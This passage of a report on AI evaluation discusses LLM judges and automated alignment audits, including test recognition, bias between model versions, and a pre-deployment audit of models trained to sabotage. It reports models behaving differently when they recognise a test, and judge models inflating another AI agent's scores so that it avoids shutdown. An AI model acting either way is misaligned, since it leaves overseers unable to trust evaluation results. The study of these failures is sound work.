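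The three judges agreed moderately well about behavior, with alpha ranging from 0.63 to 0.75 across behaviors. They agreed much less about how realistic the scenarios were, with alpha between −0.04 and 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the realism scores, which left little variation for the judges to agree on. This is plausible, since the realism scores of two judges correlated at 0.68 in the reward-hacking audits, where realism varied most. No humans scored the transcripts, so even the agreement on behavior doesn't establish that the judges were right.

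A target that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits harder to recognize, along with 70 new scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested how realistic audits still were by showing the target model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asking which was more realistic. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the target would choose the audit half the time. It chose the audit 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% with Claude Opus 4.8. When the auditor drafted several versions of each message and revised them using the target's feedback, the figures rose to 26% and 7%.

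The more realistic audits also changed which misbehavior appeared. Average scores for concerning behavior rose for both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which the new scenarios rarely provoked. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. *Improving audit realism with inference-time compute* cites earlier research with a similar contrast, in which making Claude models less aware of a test increases their misbehavior, while lower awareness in some other models is associated with less misbehavior. A ranking of models from different developers may therefore depend on how realistic the audits are.

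### Comparing models and versions

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by keeping the scenarios, auditor and judge the same for every model. Anthropic did this in Petri's first release, which ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", noting that the release contained only 111 scenarios. It also noted that Sonnet 4.5 was harder to compare precisely with other models because it tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

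A fixed judge can still make different mistakes about different models. If it accepts a share a of an agent's successes and a share b of its failures, and the agent's true success rate is s, the earlier formula for the share of flagged transcripts becomes

judged rate = a × s + b × (1 − s)

If a and b are the same for an old and a new version, the judged difference between the versions is a − b times the true one. The judge understates the difference but can't reverse it, as long as it accepts successes more often than failures. If a and b change with the version, the judged difference becomes

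(a − b) × true difference + Δa × s + Δb × (1 − s)

Here a and b are the old version's values, Δa and Δb are the changes in them, and s is the new version's success rate. Suppose both versions succeed 60% of the time and the judge accepts 85% of their successes, but accepts 50% of the old version's failures and 65% of the new one's. The judged rate rises from 71% to 77%, although the agent has not improved. These extra terms don't shrink when two versions are close in quality, so they distort close comparisons the most.

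Li found this pattern in 35 coding agents that used the same simple harness, mostly with different models. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A plausible reason is that stronger agents' failed patches look more like correct ones.

Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions using each of the three judges. Across these 60 comparisons, the judges overstated the new version's gain by an average of 2.8 points. In eight of them, the improvement was statistically significant by the judge's verdicts but not by the tests. One update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol.

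The judges were more useful for a rough ranking. Their orderings of all 35 agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ordering by test results. Among the 20 pairs, whenever the test results differed significantly, the judges never found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

GPT-6 Sol, acting as a judge, reversed the ranking of two customer-service agents. In simulated retail conversations, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the official score, but GPT-6 Sol judged it 17.8 points better. The agents' instructions prohibited calling a software tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o seldom did. The official score does not count these violations, but GPT-6 Sol cited them in nearly a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation.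 It arguably applied the instructions correctly, but its verdicts did not measure what the developer wanted to compare.

Judges can also be least reliable on the tasks that show which of two agents is better, those where one succeeds and the other fails. In Li's expert-labeled data on web agents, judges accepted 21.8% of failures on tasks where the other agent had succeeded, compared with 13.0% where both had failed. This may not be true in general, since judges of coding agents accepted fewer failed patches on issues that many other agents had solved.

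An evaluator can correct a comparison by having people label both versions' outputs on a sample of tasks and using the judge only to make the estimate more precise. The judge adds little precision, however. With 80 labeled coding tasks, it narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the difference from 14.9 to 14.2 points, about as much as labeling seven or eight more tasks would. For the web agents, it narrowed the interval by 13%. The gain is small partly because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect.

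Reusing labels from the old version is much worse. When Li corrected the new version's scores with the judge's error rates on the old one, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. Evaluators sometimes rescore a fixed set of labeled outputs to check that a judge is still reliable. This can detect a change in the judge, but not new mistakes the judge makes on a new version's outputs.

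Li could measure all this because coding tasks have tests. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model for deception or flattery usually has no equivalent tests, so the same kind of error could go unnoticed. For example, if a new version misbehaves as often as the old one but in more polite language, a judge may catch less of it and report an improvement.

### Judges that know what is at stake

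In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a judge model what its scores will lead to changes its verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt added one of three consequences: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

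The paper reports that the judges labeled fewer responses unsafe under all three conditions, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. The most striking drop was in DeepSeek-R1's rate for borderline responses, which fell from 33.1% to 23.3% under the third condition, even though that condition should have made a careful judge stricter.

The paper's detailed results imply a smaller average effect of about 2.7 points on one set of safety prompts and 0.5 on the other, or 1.6 overall. The judges became more lenient in 46 of these 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. Half of the response types were safe, so some of the leniency was an improvement because it reduced false alarms. The drop on borderline responses is more worrying.

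Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for any sign that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in any discussion of harmful content, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

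Judges may be more lenient when the consequences fall on a particular agent they have worked with. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, summarizes a study by Potter and colleagues in which models inflated another AI agent's scores when a low score would have led to its shutdown, a behavior the study calls peer-preservation. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The models favored the peer in their evaluations, and did so more after good cooperation.

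Researchers disagree about what the inflation means. Potter and colleagues define the behavior only by its outcome and don't claim that the models have social motives, although its name suggests loyalty among AI systems. The replication also tested a version in which the AI agent was replaced by a human employee who would lose their job. It found no significant difference in how far four models went to protect the human and the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs. The replication instead raises the question of whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents.

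A simpler possibility is that models avoid verdicts with severe consequences for anyone, which would also fit the leniency Gupta and colleagues observed. The effect of past cooperation might instead arise because a judge takes a good working record as evidence of good work. Neither study of peer-preservation tested these explanations.

Whatever the cause, evaluators can reduce the risk by leaving the consequences and any shared history out of the judge's prompt. Dietrich also recommends removing model names, assuming that a judge will rarely recognize which model wrote a short text in an assigned role. The paper doesn't test that assumption, and in Dietrich's separate study, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recognized which model had written the text it read.

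### Vouching that a model is safe

A person can check a failure the judge reports by reading the transcript. If the judge reports no failures, there is no particular transcript to check, so the conclusion depends entirely on the judge's ability to detect them.

Suppose a judge makes no false alarms and finds no harmful behavior in 1,000 independent transcripts. If it catches every case, the true rate of harmful behavior could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 80% of cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.37%, or some 3,700 harmful responses in a million conversations. If it never recognizes a certain kind of harm, its results put no limit on how common that harm could be. The first two limits apply only to situations like those in the transcripts.

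*Automated alignment evaluations have a place* distinguishes random noise in a judge's scores from blind spots that persist however many transcripts the judge reads. Judges related to the target are a particular concern because similar training may have taught both models to see the same behavior as acceptable. Adding judges from other developers helps only partly, since the strongest models from different families also share many errors. The target may also behave unusually well if it recognizes the test or knows which model will judge it.

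Evaluators can test for blind spots by running the whole audit on models they have trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models and flagged the three trained to sabotage Anthropic and neither of the two benign ones. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the procedure would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company.

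The word "overtly" matters because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Because a person took part, the result supports using a peer to assist a human auditor but doesn't show that the peer could have vouched for the models on its own.
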